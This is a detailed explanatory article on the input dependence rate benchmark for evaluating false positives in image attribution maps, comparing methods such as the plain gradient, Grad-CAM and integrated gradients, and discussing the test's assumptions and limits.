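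A current library may not process the maps in the same way as the original study. The standard greyscale function in the *Saliency Library*, from Google's PAIR research group, takes the absolute value of each colour channel before combining them, then clips the result at a chosen percentile and scales it to between 0 and 1. Yang and Kim average the signed values, so if a pixel's three channels score 3, −3 and 0, they cancel out under their method but not under this function.

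Captum, a library for PyTorch, offers a positive-only option but defines outliers differently. It adds up the scores from smallest to largest and sets the threshold at the score where the running total reaches a set percentage of the whole, 98 per cent by default. In a map of 1,000 pixels where ten score 100 and the rest score 1, the ordinary 98th percentile is 1, because 990 of the pixels score no more than that. Captum's threshold is 100, because the ten highest-scoring pixels hold about half of the total attribution. A region whose pixels all score 1 would get a region score of 1 when divided by the ordinary percentile and 0.01 when divided by Captum's threshold.

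## What the test has found for different attribution methods

Two published studies report IDR results. Yang and Kim ran the test on ten kinds of scene in 2019, and Li and colleagues ran it on a hundred in December 2020. The plain gradient did very well in both studies, but their results for Grad-CAM differ.

### The 2019 results

Yang and Kim compared Grad-CAM, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and gradient times input on their ResNet50 scene classifier. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient had the highest IDRs in both the first version of the paper, which used 100 image pairs, and the revised version, which used ten trials of 100 pairs. Yang and Kim describe the gradient as the least computationally demanding method and its performance as "nearly the best", which implies that Grad-CAM was slightly ahead. They present the rates only in a bar chart, and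 the numbers above the bars in the revised version are standard deviations, not IDRs.

Yang and Kim say that it is hard to tell which method does better by looking at the maps, especially across many images. They recommend Grad-CAM and the plain gradient when a low false positive rate is critical. These are also the two methods whose maps changed substantially when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights, so the same methods did well on two quite different tests, although Kim worked on both.

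The revised chart includes extra bars for a robustness test that the caption doesn't explain. Yang and Kim probably varied the size and location of the objects, as they did for a companion measure, where the results held. Size could matter because a larger object hides more of the scene, which should make attribution more likely to fall.

### The larger test in 2020

Li and colleagues worried that ten objects and ten scenes were too few to support general conclusions. Their version combines 53 kinds of object with 100 kinds of scene, which makes 5,300 combinations. They used 2,646,328 training images, nearly 500 per combination, and 378,830 evaluation images. They trained two scene classifiers, a ResNet50 and a VGG16, which is an older 16-layer design without ResNet's shortcut connections.

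The test was run on five attribution methods. Occlusion and RISE, which hide parts of an image and measure how the class score changes, were left out because running them on so many images would have taken too long. The table gives the share of image pairs in which attribution on the covered region rose when the object was added, so lower is better. The last two columns convert this to the original IDR, assuming there were no ties. Any ties would lower those figures.

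| Attribution method | Rose, ResNet50 | Rose, VGG16 | Highest possible original IDR, ResNet50 | Highest possible original IDR, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.5% | 0.6% | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Guided backpropagation | 20.1% | 2.7% | 79.9% | 97.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 11.2% | 12.4% | 88.8% | 87.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 9.0% | 19.6% | 91.0% | 80.4% |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 20.3% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 71.7% |

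Every method did better than the 50 per cent expected from random maps. If all the evaluation images were counted, the plain gradient failed on about 1,900 pairs with ResNet50, and Grad-CAM failed on about 34,000.

Most of these gaps are too large to be due to chance. Even if the images use only MiniPlaces's 10,000 validation photographs as backgrounds, and all images with the same background succeed or fail together, a rate of 20 per cent has a standard error of only 0.4 percentage points. The gap between guided backpropagation and contrastive excitation backpropagation on ResNet50 is smaller than that, so those two methods perform about equally.

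The text of the paper doesn't quite match its table. Li and colleagues write that Grad-CAM "falls back" on ResNet50, although it came second on that network and did much worse on VGG16. They may mean only that it no longer matched the plain gradient, as it had in 2019. They also write that the advanced methods derived from the gradient get a lower IDR. Under their own definition, a lower IDR would make those methods better, but all of them have higher rates in the table. Perhaps they mistakenly used the original definition, where lower is worse. The table does support their remark that Grad-CAM's ranking was opposite on the two networks, since it was second of five on ResNet50 and fourth of five on VGG16.

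### Why the plain gradient does well

Yang and Kim explain the small gradients on the object as a result of training. The object doesn't help identify the scene, so the trained network's class scores should be insensitive to the object's pixels, and the gradient measures this sensitivity. They offer this as an intuition in an appendix and don't test it experimentally.

The larger study offers some support. On ResNet50, the gradient map's average region score was 0.019 for the scene classifier, which doesn't need the object, and 0.090 for the object classifier, which does. On VGG16, the scores were 0.018 and 0.105.

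But this can't be the whole explanation, because contrastive excitation backpropagation had an even larger contrast on ResNet50 (0.025 against 0.293) and still had the worst IDR result. To count toward the IDR, the score must fall when the object is added, so a low score on the object isn't enough.

This suggests another reason for the gradient's success, though neither study tested it. A gradient map is noisy and gives some attribution to practically every part of a scene, so the region score can nearly always fall when the object is added. A method that concentrates its attribution in a few places leaves most patches near zero even without the object. If a patch scores 0.001 without the object and 0.004 with it, the pair counts as a failure, though the difference is too small to notice. This could account for some of the failures of contrastive excitation backpropagation. Li and colleagues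 call its attributions unreasonable on both networks but don't explain them or report how large the rises were.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* measures how concentrated attribution maps are, with higher scores meaning more concentrated. On a ResNet50 trained on ordinary photographs, the plain gradient scored 0.46 and integrated gradients 0.62, which fits the idea that methods with more evenly spread maps do better on the input dependence rate (IDR). But SmoothGrad scored only 0.34 and still did worse than the plain gradient on the IDR in 2019, so an even spread of attribution doesn't guarantee a good result.

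### Multiplying by the image

Integrated gradients and gradient times input both multiply by pixel values, which can bring the object back into the map. Take a single pixel of dark bamboo with a value of 0.2 and a gradient of 0.3. A bright dog covers it, with a value of 0.9 and a gradient of 0.1. The gradient has fallen by two thirds, but the product has risen from 0.06 to 0.09. If $d$ is the gradient and $x$ the pixel value, both positive, the product falls only when

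$$\frac{d^{+}}{d^{-}} < \frac{x^{-}}{x^{+}}$$

where + marks the image with the object and − the image without it. Here the dog is 4.5 times as bright as the bamboo, so the gradient would have to shrink by more than a factor of 4.5.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, in *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023), demonstrate the same dependence for integrated gradients with a small function of two inputs:

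$$F(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases} x_1 + 3x_2 & \text{if both are at most 1} \\ 3x_1 + x_2 & \text{if both are above 1} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

At the points (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 4), the second line applies, and the plain gradient is (3, 1) at both. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives (2.5, 3.5) at the first point and (10, 6) at the second, so it ranks the second input higher at the first point and the first input higher at the second, even though the gradient is the same. This happens because the path from the baseline passes through the region where the first line applies, and that region takes up a larger share of the path to the nearer point. Like gradient times input, integrated gradients with a black baseline also gives black pixels zero attribution, so an image with a black dog added could pass the IDR test because of the dog's colour.

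Yang and Kim blamed multiplication by the input for failures on a companion measure, not on the IDR. The 2020 figures are consistent with this explanation. Integrated gradients failed at nearly the same rate on both networks, 11.2 and 12.4 per cent, as expected if the cause lay mainly in the images. Matching the brightness of each object to the patch it covers would test this directly. If brightness is the main problem, the failure rate should drop towards the plain gradient's.

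### Edges and coarse grids

Guided backpropagation tends to trace edges. Li and colleagues noticed high scores along the edge of the object in their sample maps, and pasting in a cut-out adds a sharp outline. But the object also covers edges in the scene. A dog pasted over bamboo stems may hide more edges than it adds, while on a bare wall nearly all the edges in that area come from the dog. If edges were the main cause of failures, the failures should be concentrated on smooth backgrounds, but neither study checked this.

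The edge explanation also doesn't account for a large difference between networks. Guided backpropagation failed on 20.1 per cent of pairs with ResNet50 but only 2.7 per cent with VGG16, using the same images. Some property of the network must matter too, but Li and colleagues don't suggest which.

Grad-CAM's failures probably come from its coarse grid. A cell on the dog's border covers both the dog and the bamboo, and enlarging the map spreads the cell's score over both, so high attribution that belongs to the bamboo can spill onto the dog. Li and colleagues blame low resolution for Grad-CAM's weakness on false positives in general. They base this on sample maps and on a companion measure, where Grad-CAM did better on VGG16, whose grid is 14 by 14 cells instead of 7 by 7.

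On the IDR it did worse on VGG16, which has the finer grid, with more than twice as many failures. This is hard to reconcile with the spillover explanation, because spillover should be a smaller problem on a finer grid. If the object is a square $L$ cells wide, placed at random, then on average $(L-1)^2$ cells lie entirely inside it, out of a total area of $L^2$ cells. For an object between a third and half the width of the image, $L$ is between 2.3 and 3.5 on ResNet50, so about 33 to 51 per cent of the object's area is in cells that contain no scene. On VGG16, $L$ is between 4.7 and 7 and the share is 62 to 73 per cent.

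Spillover also doesn't easily produce a rise in the region score. When the dog is absent, the border cells contain only bamboo and should score at least as high as when the dog is present, so something else has to change for the score to rise. Two conjectures are that the network might rely more on the bamboo next to the dog once the rest is hidden, or that the map's maximum might fall, so that scaling raises the other scores.

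A higher average region score does not mean that attribution rose in more pairs. For Grad-CAM on the scene classifiers, the average was 0.261 on ResNet50 and 0.114 on VGG16, but attribution rose in more pairs on VGG16.

### Why Grad-CAM did worse the second time

In 2019 Grad-CAM did as well as the plain gradient or slightly better. In 2020 it had 18 times as many failures on the same network design, ResNet50. The reversed definition can't be the cause, because it no longer counts Grad-CAM's ties as failures, which should have lowered its failure count.

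Chance is also an unlikely explanation. If the true rates in 2019 had been 99.5 per cent for the gradient and 91 per cent for Grad-CAM, the gap of 8.5 points would have been about nine standard errors in 1,000 independent pairs and would almost certainly have shown up in the ten trials.

The remaining possible explanations are differences in the data, the training and the processing of the maps. A classifier with a hundred scene classes has to make finer distinctions than one with ten, and may use different parts of the image. Li and colleagues conclude that different datasets can lead to different results. They also report, without giving figures, that rankings changed when they varied the hyperparameters (the settings chosen by the experimenter) but kept the network design and the measure the same. Some of the differences in the table may therefore be due to two particular networks rather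 than the attribution methods. Li and colleagues also don't report how accurate their scene classifiers were with and without objects, so one of the networks may have relied on objects more than the other.

The treatment of negative scores could have changed how the other methods compared with Grad-CAM. Yang and Kim kept only positive scores, while Li and colleagues don't specify what they did with negative ones for this test. This choice wouldn't affect Grad-CAM, which has no negative scores, but it could change the gradient's results. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) shows that signs can matter in a test that deletes parts of an image step by step. Absolute scores did better than signed ones when the map was computed once, at the start, but when it was recomputed after every deletion, the signed versions of integrated gradients and gradient times input became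 the best methods.

### How far the rankings carry over

The rankings of the five methods on ResNet50 and VGG16 have a Spearman correlation of 0.6, on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Chance alone would produce at least this much agreement more than one time in six, since 21 of the 120 possible orderings of five methods match a given ranking that well. The clearest agreement is that the plain gradient ranks first and contrastive excitation backpropagation last on both networks.

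Both designs are convolutional networks. Many current image classifiers are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention to combine information from across the image. *Does Explainability Transfer?*, from August 2026, compared 13 attribution methods on one convolutional network and seven transformers or hybrids, using 1,000 photographs. It ranked the methods by the pointing game, which counts how often a map's highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box around the object, rather than by the IDR. The average rank correlation between pairs of networks was 0.35. It was only 0.17 between ResNet50 and EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with a form of attention that needs less computation.

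Grad-CAM's pointing game score was 98 per cent on ResNet50 but 55 per cent on EfficientViT-B2, below the 61 per cent for random points. The grid was 7 by 7, the same as on another transformer, Swin-B, where Grad-CAM scored 100 per cent, so resolution doesn't explain the low score. The study found that EfficientViT's final features varied much less from place to place than Swin's, though it measured this on only 20 images. The plain gradient's score also fell, from 82 per cent on ResNet50 to 65 per cent on ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer.

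These figures can't predict IDR scores, because the pointing game rewards attribution on the object and the IDR penalises it, but they are a good reason not to assume that the gradient's near-perfect result would hold on a transformer.

As of December 2026, there appear to be no published IDR scores later than those of Li and colleagues, and none for vision transformers. Researchers have also used the images without calculating the rate. *Self-Interpretable Model with Transformation Equivariant Interpretation* (2021) trained a new kind of classifier on the BAM dataset, once with object labels and once with scene labels, and compared its maps with those of other methods by eye.

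## What a fall in attribution shows and does not show

Every IDR result rests on the same argument:

1. The added object matters less to the scene classifier than the part of the scene it covers.
2. A faithful map gives a lower score to whatever matters less.
3. Therefore, adding the object lowers the region score of a faithful map, and a rise is a false positive.

A fall in attribution shows that the map responded in one way that a faithful map should, but it doesn't prove that the map is faithful. A map might put nearly all its attribution on a cloud that has no effect on the classifier and still pass, because its attribution on the covered region dropped from 0.02 to 0.01. The cloud is a false positive too, but the IDR measures attribution only in the covered region. The IDR also doesn't detect important bamboo that the map fails to highlight. Yang and Kim accept this second limitation.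 They designed the benchmark for false positives only and suggest that others develop measures for false negatives.

A rise in attribution contradicts the prediction. It could mean either that the map is unfaithful or that one of the premises is false for that image pair, but the IDR always counts it as a fault in the map.

### Whether the object matters less in every pair

Yang and Kim checked the classifier with averages and percentages over many images, whereas the IDR scores each pair separately. The objects are placed at random, so a dog may cover a dense clump of bamboo in one image and a patch of empty sky in the next. The empty sky matters so little to the classification that the dog can hardly matter less.

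For one common meaning of "matter", it is easy to check each pair. Suppose a region's contribution is the amount by which the class score drops when grey pixels replace the region. The two images in a pair differ only inside the covered region, so greying it turns both of them into the same image, $x^{g}$. The difference between the two contributions is then

$$\big[S_c(x^{-}) - S_c(x^{g})\big] - \big[S_c(x^{+}) - S_c(x^{g})\big] = S_c(x^{-}) - S_c(x^{+})$$

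The grey image cancels out, so the scene patch contributed more than the object exactly when the class score is higher without the object. Checking this takes two runs through the network and no attribution map. Neither published study reports an IDR computed only on the pairs that meet this condition.

Yang and Kim's scene classifier became more confident without the object on 79.5 or 86.7 per cent of images, depending on which figure is right, and its confidence stayed about the same on the rest. On those remaining images, a perfect map of contributions would show almost no difference between the object and the scene behind it, so its region score might fall about half the time. Its overall IDR would then be roughly 90 or 93 per cent. The plain gradient scored 99.5 per cent in 2020, but on a different network, so the comparison is loose. If that network behaved similarly, the gradient's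 region score fell on many pairs in which the object contributed about as much as the scene behind it.

An object can also affect the classifier by lowering the class score. Suppose the score is 10 with a grey patch, 11 with the original bamboo and 8 with a dog. The bamboo contributes 1 and the dog contributes −2. The dog's signed contribution is lower, but the dog changes the score by twice as much as the bamboo does, so a map of absolute effects should get brighter when the dog is added. Yang and Kim avoid this problem by keeping only positive attribution scores, but anyone who uses absolute values needs a different check of the classifier.

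### Low rates that come from the classifier

A faithful map could get a low rate on the network that Yang and Kim trained at $k = 0.1$. A dog is enough for that network to identify a bamboo forest, so a faithful map should often get brighter when a dog is added to an image of one. The IDR would count each of those correct responses as a false positive.

The IDR uses the $k = 1$ network because its balanced training removes the reward for using objects, but the finished network may still use them. It could learn an accidental association from its particular training photographs, or still rely on objects because of its earlier training on ImageNet, where recognising objects was the whole task. Scoring only correctly classified images does not exclude those that the network classified correctly partly because of the object.

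You can't tell from a network's accuracy how it reaches its answers. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that describe a simple kind of chaos, and used the equations to calculate the true effect of each input. The network's forecasts accounted for 99.99 per cent of the variation in new data, but its sensitivities and attributions could be furthest from the true ones where its forecasts were most accurate.

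Li and colleagues raise a similar problem with the pointing game. A poor score could mean that the attribution method failed to find what the network used, or that the network didn't use the object. They don't apply this objection to the IDR, but it seems to fit. With the same images and calculation, guided backpropagation had more than seven times as many failures on ResNet50 as on VGG16. ResNet50 may have relied on the objects more, or guided backpropagation may suit its design less well. The rates alone can't distinguish these explanations.

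Comparing methods on the same image pair would help identify the cause of a rise in attribution. If several quite different methods all show the rise, the classifier is a likely cause. If only one does, the cause is more probably that method or what it measures.

### Recognising an object in order to discount it

The balanced dataset ensures that an object reveals nothing about the scene. A classifier may still have a use for it, because an input that is worthless on its own can help to interpret other inputs. Such an input is a suppressor variable. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a minimal example. The right answer $z$ is either −1 or 1, and the classifier receives two inputs:

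$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

where $\eta$ is random noise. The second input has no relation to the answer, so a classifier that used only $x_2$ would be guessing. But subtracting it from the first removes the noise and leaves $z$ exactly. Suppose $z = 1$ and $\eta = -1.5$. Then $x_1 = -0.5$, and a classifier that went by the sign of $x_1$ would wrongly answer −1. Subtracting $x_2$ gives $-0.5 + 1.5 = 1$, the right answer.

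The best classifier therefore has weights of 1 and −1. The gradient of a linear classifier is its weights, so a gradient map gives the related and unrelated inputs scores of equal size and opposite sign. In a more general version of the example, the unrelated input can have more than twice the weight of the related one. Wilming and colleagues show mathematically that integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME also give the unrelated input a non-zero score. SHAP and LIME are popular methods that alter the inputs and measure how the output changes.

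Keeping only positive scores would remove $x_2$ from this map, but only because its weight happens to be negative. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where $x_1 = y - x_2$ and $y$ is the answer. The best classifier there adds the two inputs, so both weights are positive.

Haufe and colleagues mention lighting, weather and uninformative objects that hide part of an informative one as possible suppressors in image classification. A dog pasted over bamboo is close to the last of these. Suppose a network identifies bamboo forests partly by the amount of green. A green backpack in a bedroom would raise the bamboo forest score unless the network detected the backpack and ignored its pixels. If it did, the score would depend heavily on those pixels, and repainting a few so that the backpack no longer looked like one might make the score jump.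 Yet removing the whole backpack would change almost nothing, because the network was already ignoring its green. Yang and Kim's finding that most predictions barely change without the object is therefore compatible with high sensitivity to the object's individual pixels.

It is unclear how much of this happens in practice. Schrouff and colleagues did not detect three of the objects in the scene classifier's activations, which suggests that the classifier doesn't identify which object is present. But it might still discount a pasted shape without identifying it.

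Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) report a more direct test in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, using 4,800 photographs of each, and added a translucent watermark to some of the photographs. In the balanced version, half the cats and half the dogs had the watermark, so it did not help distinguish them, but a network could benefit from subtracting it to recover the picture underneath. If this kind of suppression were the main reason for attribution on the watermark, networks trained on the balanced version should have put more attribution there than networks trained without watermarks, but they put less. An opaque dog offers even less scope for suppression, since no picture shows through it.

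But if a scene classifier does use the dog in this way, whether high attribution on the dog is an error depends on what "important" means. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) separates two meanings. An input can be important because it influences the model's decision, or because it is statistically related to the prediction target. In the example above, both inputs influence the decision, but only $x_1$ is statistically related to the target.

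They favour requiring a statistical relation, because people tend to assume one. In their medical example, a physiological marker indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women. The disease is equally common in both. A good model uses the patient's sex to correct the marker, but a clinician who sees "sex" highlighted may wrongly conclude that the disease is related to sex.

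*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, by Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), likewise treats attribution on a suppressor as a false positive. They extend the problem to a non-linear classifier, which is closer to the networks in the IDR. Its three inputs are $s_1 + d$, $s_2 - d$ and $d$, and the answer is the sign of $s_1 s_2$. The best classifier uses the third input to cancel $d$ from the other two:

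$$f(x) = (x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3) = s_1 s_2$$

The gradient with respect to the third input is $s_1 - s_2$. If $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = -1$, this is 2, while the gradients for the other two inputs are −1 and 1. The third input therefore has the largest score, even though it has no relation to the answer. PatternLocal, a method proposed to fix this, looks at training examples similar to the one being explained and measures how strongly each input varies with the output of a simple local approximation to the classifier. For this example, it gives the third input a score of zero. It uses the approximation's output instead of the true label because using the label would explain the task rather than the model.

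The right meaning depends on what the map is for. Haufe and colleagues point out that a developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know everything the model uses, including suppressors. Someone looking for inputs that carry information about a disease needs to exclude suppressors.

Yang and Kim define a false positive by what the model uses, but much of their argument comes from the statistics of the dataset. Their case is strong if relevance means a statistical relation to the scene label. The added object has no such relation and the patch behind it usually has some, so attribution in that region should nearly always fall. But faithfulness concerns what influences the model's output, and a rise might correctly show that the classifier recognised the object and allowed for it. Wilming and colleagues place Yang and Kim's paper among evaluations that measure secondary qualities of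 a map instead of its correctness. That seems too harsh on the IDR, which uses exactly the kind of input that Wilming and colleagues' own definition rules out as important.

### Sensitivity and contribution

Even among maps of influence, importance has more than one meaning. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish the effect of a tiny change in an input from the effect of having that input at all, compared with a baseline. Their example is a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments:

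$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds far more to the final capital in the second investment than in the first. If the investor put 10,000 dollars into the first and 500 into the second, they contribute 10,500 and 5,000 dollars to the final capital. The first contributes more than twice as much, so ranking the investments by contribution reverses the ranking by sensitivity, though both rankings are correct.

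Sensitivity and contribution can disagree completely. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) uses the function $\sin(X_1) + \cos(X_2)$ with both inputs at zero. The slope is 1 in the direction of $X_1$ and 0 in the direction of $X_2$, so the output is sensitive only to $X_1$. But $\sin(0) = 0$ and $\cos(0) = 1$, so the whole output of 1 comes from the term with $X_2$. The units also differ, since sensitivity is an amount of output per unit of input and contribution is an amount of output.

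The plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity. Integrated gradients measures contribution, and gradient times input approximates it. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) reserves the word "attribution" for methods whose scores add up to the output, which excludes the plain gradient. Higgs and colleagues' experiment shows that the difference matters in practice. They had to derive separate reference answers for sensitivity and contribution from the Lorenz equations, and they conclude that the families of methods measure different things instead of approximating one true explanation.

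For the IDR, this means that a map can be right about sensitivity and fail. Take a classifier whose score for bamboo forest rises with the amount of visible bamboo until it reaches 1, then stays flat, like the toy network that Sundararajan and colleagues used to illustrate saturation. Suppose the covered region supplies 0.8 units of bamboo and the rest of the image supplies another 0.8:

| | Total bamboo | Class score | Gradient in the region | Contribution of the region |
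|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the dog | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| With the dog | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

Without the dog, the image has more bamboo than a score of 1.0 requires, so a small change anywhere leaves the score the same and the gradient is zero. The region contributes 0.2, because removing its bamboo would lower the score to 0.8. The dog covers the surplus bamboo. Adding green anywhere, including in the dog's pixels, would then raise the score, so the region's gradient rises from 0 to 1 while its contribution falls to zero. The IDR would record a false positive even though the gradient map measured sensitivity correctly.

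The gradient's near-perfect rates in 2020 suggest that this was rare in those two networks. But those rates are evidence only about sensitivity. They show that small changes to the object's pixels usually affected the class score less than small changes to the scene pixels did, not that the highlighted scene pixels produced the score. The gap between the plain gradient and integrated gradients is hard to interpret as a difference in quality, since a perfect map of sensitivity and a perfect map of contributions could get different rates on the same images.

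### Passing without consulting the classifier

An attribution method can get an IDR near 100 per cent without using the scene classifier. It could run a separate object detector on each image, give every pixel of any object it finds a score of 0, and give all other pixels a score of 1. If the detector finds an added dog, the region the dog covers scores 0 with the dog and 1 without it, so the pair passes, unless the detector also finds an object in that region of the bare scene.

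This trick would work particularly well on the larger dataset, because Li and colleagues filtered both the cut-outs and the scenes with an object detector, which removed many of the images on which it would fail. It would produce the same map for a trained network, a random one or one that relied entirely on dogs. Tests that compare maps across networks would expose it, but the IDR is calculated for one network at a time.

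Nobody would propose this as an attribution method. The practical worry is that real methods might partly work this way, responding to how the object looks instead of what the network does with it. Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment provides evidence that some do. They trained networks on three versions of the cat and dog photographs:

- in the first, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had the watermark, so it was a useful clue;
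- in the second, half of each had it, so it was no clue at all;
- in the third, none had it.

They then ran every network on the same test photographs with and without the watermark, producing image pairs much like those used for the IDR. For each map, they divided the average attribution in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image.

The networks did learn different things. Those trained with the watermark as a clue had an area under the ROC curve (a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) of 0.92 when the clue held and 0.79 when it didn't. The maps hardly reflected this difference. The relative attribution in the watermark's area was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, however the network had been trained. The presence of the watermark accounted for 45 to 67 per cent of the variation, depending on the method, while whether it was a clue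 or evenly balanced accounted for 2 to 3 per cent.

Clark and colleagues then reversed the way the computer stores colours, so that 1 meant dark and 0 meant bright, and repeated the experiment. The pictures were the same, and new networks reached similar accuracy. But the watermark brightens the picture, so it now had lower numbers than its surroundings. Adding it now lowered the relative attribution instead of raising it for integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (a related method that averages over several baselines) and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes the class score back through the network by fixed rules).

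On the networks from balanced training, a fall in attribution improves the IDR score, so changing the number code alone would turn a bad result into a good one. Attribution from the same three methods also fell on the networks that used the watermark as a clue, where a faithful map would be expected to show a rise. In both cases the fall came largely from the pixel values.

This evidence has limits. The watermark was translucent and left some of the animal visible, so the comparison with an opaque dog is inexact. Clark and colleagues used absolute scores and one type of convolutional network. They also didn't test the plain gradient or Grad-CAM, the two methods with the best IDRs in 2019. The plain gradient doesn't multiply by pixel values, so it is less likely to depend on the code. For integrated gradients, however, a high IDR on dark objects would show little.

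Yang and Kim present their benchmark as a quick pre-check to run before more demanding evaluations, and a pre-check doesn't have to catch every bad method. That is a reasonable answer to the objection that an object detector would pass, since a later test would catch it. But because the pre-check can miss bad methods, nobody should cite a high IDR as evidence that a method is faithful.

### Are scenes without objects unfamiliar?

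Tests that delete the highest-scoring pixels use images unlike the training data. Yang and Kim consider it an advantage that their own inputs are in-distribution, meaning they resemble the training images.

At $k = 1$, every training image contains a pasted object, so the network never saw a scene without one during fine-tuning. Yet the image without the object provides the baseline score for the region. If unfamiliarity raises that score, some falls in attribution will be unrelated to the object's importance.

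Unfamiliar things can attract attribution. In the watermark experiment, networks that had never seen the watermark gave it more attribution than networks from balanced training, and this difference in training accounted for 10 to 33 per cent of the variation. An object-free scene is less unfamiliar, because it lacks an object but contains nothing new. Each background photograph appears several times in the dataset with objects in different places, so any given patch of bamboo was probably visible in most of the training copies.

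The scene classifier also seems to handle object-free scenes well, since it was about as accurate on them as on scenes with objects. But accuracy is an incomplete check, because a gradient map depends on how the score changes when the image changes slightly, and two networks can agree on every label while having different gradients. The balanced networks in the watermark study did as well on photographs without the watermark as on their training mixture, but half of their training photographs had no watermark, so that result doesn't settle the question either.

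Yang and Kim's claim holds as a comparison, since a whole photograph is much closer to the training images than one with scattered pixels deleted. A simple way to remove the remaining doubt would be to train a network with no object in half the images of every scene class. The object still wouldn't help identify the scene class, but the network would have seen both kinds of image in each pair. Comparing the IDR of networks trained with and without this change would show how much the unfamiliar scenes affect it.

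### Does failing an easy test predict failing a hard one?

Yang and Kim's defence of the pre-check also depends on the argument that, because their test is artificial and fairly easy, a method that fails it is unlikely to do well on harder, more realistic problems. If they are right, a low IDR is useful even though a high one proves little.

How useful depends on how often faithful methods fail. Suppose that half of all candidate methods are faithful, that 95 per cent of the faithful ones pass and that 60 per cent of the unfaithful ones also pass. Among methods that fail, the share that are faithful is

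$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.05}{0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.40} \approx 11\%$$

Among methods that pass, 61 per cent are faithful. With these invented figures, the pre-check is good for identifying methods to reject but poor for identifying methods to trust, as its defenders would want. Now suppose that only 70 per cent of faithful methods pass, because some measure contribution where the test suits sensitivity, or because the classifier reacts to objects more than intended. Then 43 per cent of the methods that fail are faithful, compared with 54 per cent of those that pass, so the result is little help in judging a method. No one has measured the real figures, and the objections above are all reasons to think that faithful methods sometimes fail.

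The argument also assumes that tests differ mainly in difficulty, so a method that fails an easy one will fail the rest. Results from Li and colleagues count against this assumption. They also ran an insertion test on ordinary photographs, in which they started from a blurred image, restored pixels in order of attribution score, and measured how quickly the class probability recovered. Contrastive excitation backpropagation, which had the worst IDR, did better than guided backpropagation and much better than the plain gradient. The plain gradient tied for last place with integrated gradients, although it had the best IDR by a wide margin.

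The insertion test isn't reliable. Half-restored images are unlike those the network was trained on, and in one of Li and colleagues' examples, adding a few more pixels raised the probability from near zero to nearly one. But the reversal does show that a method can do poorly on one test and well on another. Li and colleagues doubt that the rankings carry over to other datasets, though they still regard the benchmark as a rigorous test for people developing new methods.

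The argument is strongest when a method fails badly and other likely explanations have been ruled out. If the region score rises on most pairs, even though the class score is higher without the object and other methods show a fall, the method is highlighting something the classifier evidently did not need, and there is little reason to expect it to do better in a harder setting. None of the methods in the 2020 study came close to failing in this way. For the worst method, the region score rose on 28.3 per cent of pairs, well below the 50 per cent expected from random maps. Yang and Kim set no threshold for failure.

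## Tests where attribution should rise or stay the same

Yang and Kim published the IDR with two other measures, and a map that passes the IDR can still fail either one. The model contrast score keeps the image fixed and changes the classifier, which should raise attribution on the object. The input independence rate adds a patch that leaves the classifier's output almost unchanged, so attribution should stay almost the same.

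### One image, two classifiers

The object classifier and the scene classifier were trained on the same composite images. In a picture of a dog in a bamboo forest, the object classifier should label the dog, which is no use for labeling the scene. A faithful method should therefore give the dog more attribution for the object classifier than for the scene classifier.

Let $G(f)$ be the average region score of the object, over many correctly classified images, when the method explains classifier $f$. With $f_o$ for the object classifier and $f_s$ for the scene classifier, the model contrast score (MCS) is

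$$\text{MCS} = G(f_o) - G(f_s)$$

A higher score is better. A method that ignores the classifier produces the same map for both classifiers, so the two averages are equal and the score is zero. The object detector that could get nearly 100 per cent on the IDR therefore scores zero here, as does an edge detector. The zero is guaranteed only if both averages cover the same images. Yang and Kim's formula uses a single set of correctly classified images, but they don't specify which classifier has to be correct.

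The MCS has a weakness too, because it doesn't check whether either map is right. Suppose the dog scores 0.9 for the object classifier and 0.6 for the scene classifier, while the bamboo scores 0.1 for both. The MCS is 0.3, a respectable score, even though the scene classifier's map makes the dog look six times as important as the bamboo. The IDR would usually catch this, since the region the dog covers would probably score far less than 0.6 without the dog.

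On 10,000 images, Grad-CAM had the highest MCS of the methods that produce maps. SmoothGrad came next, ahead of the plain gradient and the others. Changing the size and position of the objects made little difference.

The watermark experiment, in which the maps hardly reflected what each network had learned, is close to a model contrast test. Clark and colleagues point out that when the watermark always sits in the same place, its absence is also a clue, because a picture without it probably shows a cat. A faithful map of those networks should therefore highlight that area with or without the watermark. The maps highlighted it only when the watermark was present, and they resembled the output of an edge filter that uses no network.

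### TCAV and the commonality series

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) had the highest MCS. It measures how a human concept, such as "dog", affects a model's predictions for a class across many images, and it doesn't produce a map. Kim, one of the benchmark's creators, had introduced TCAV with other researchers in 2018, so she was also testing her own method.

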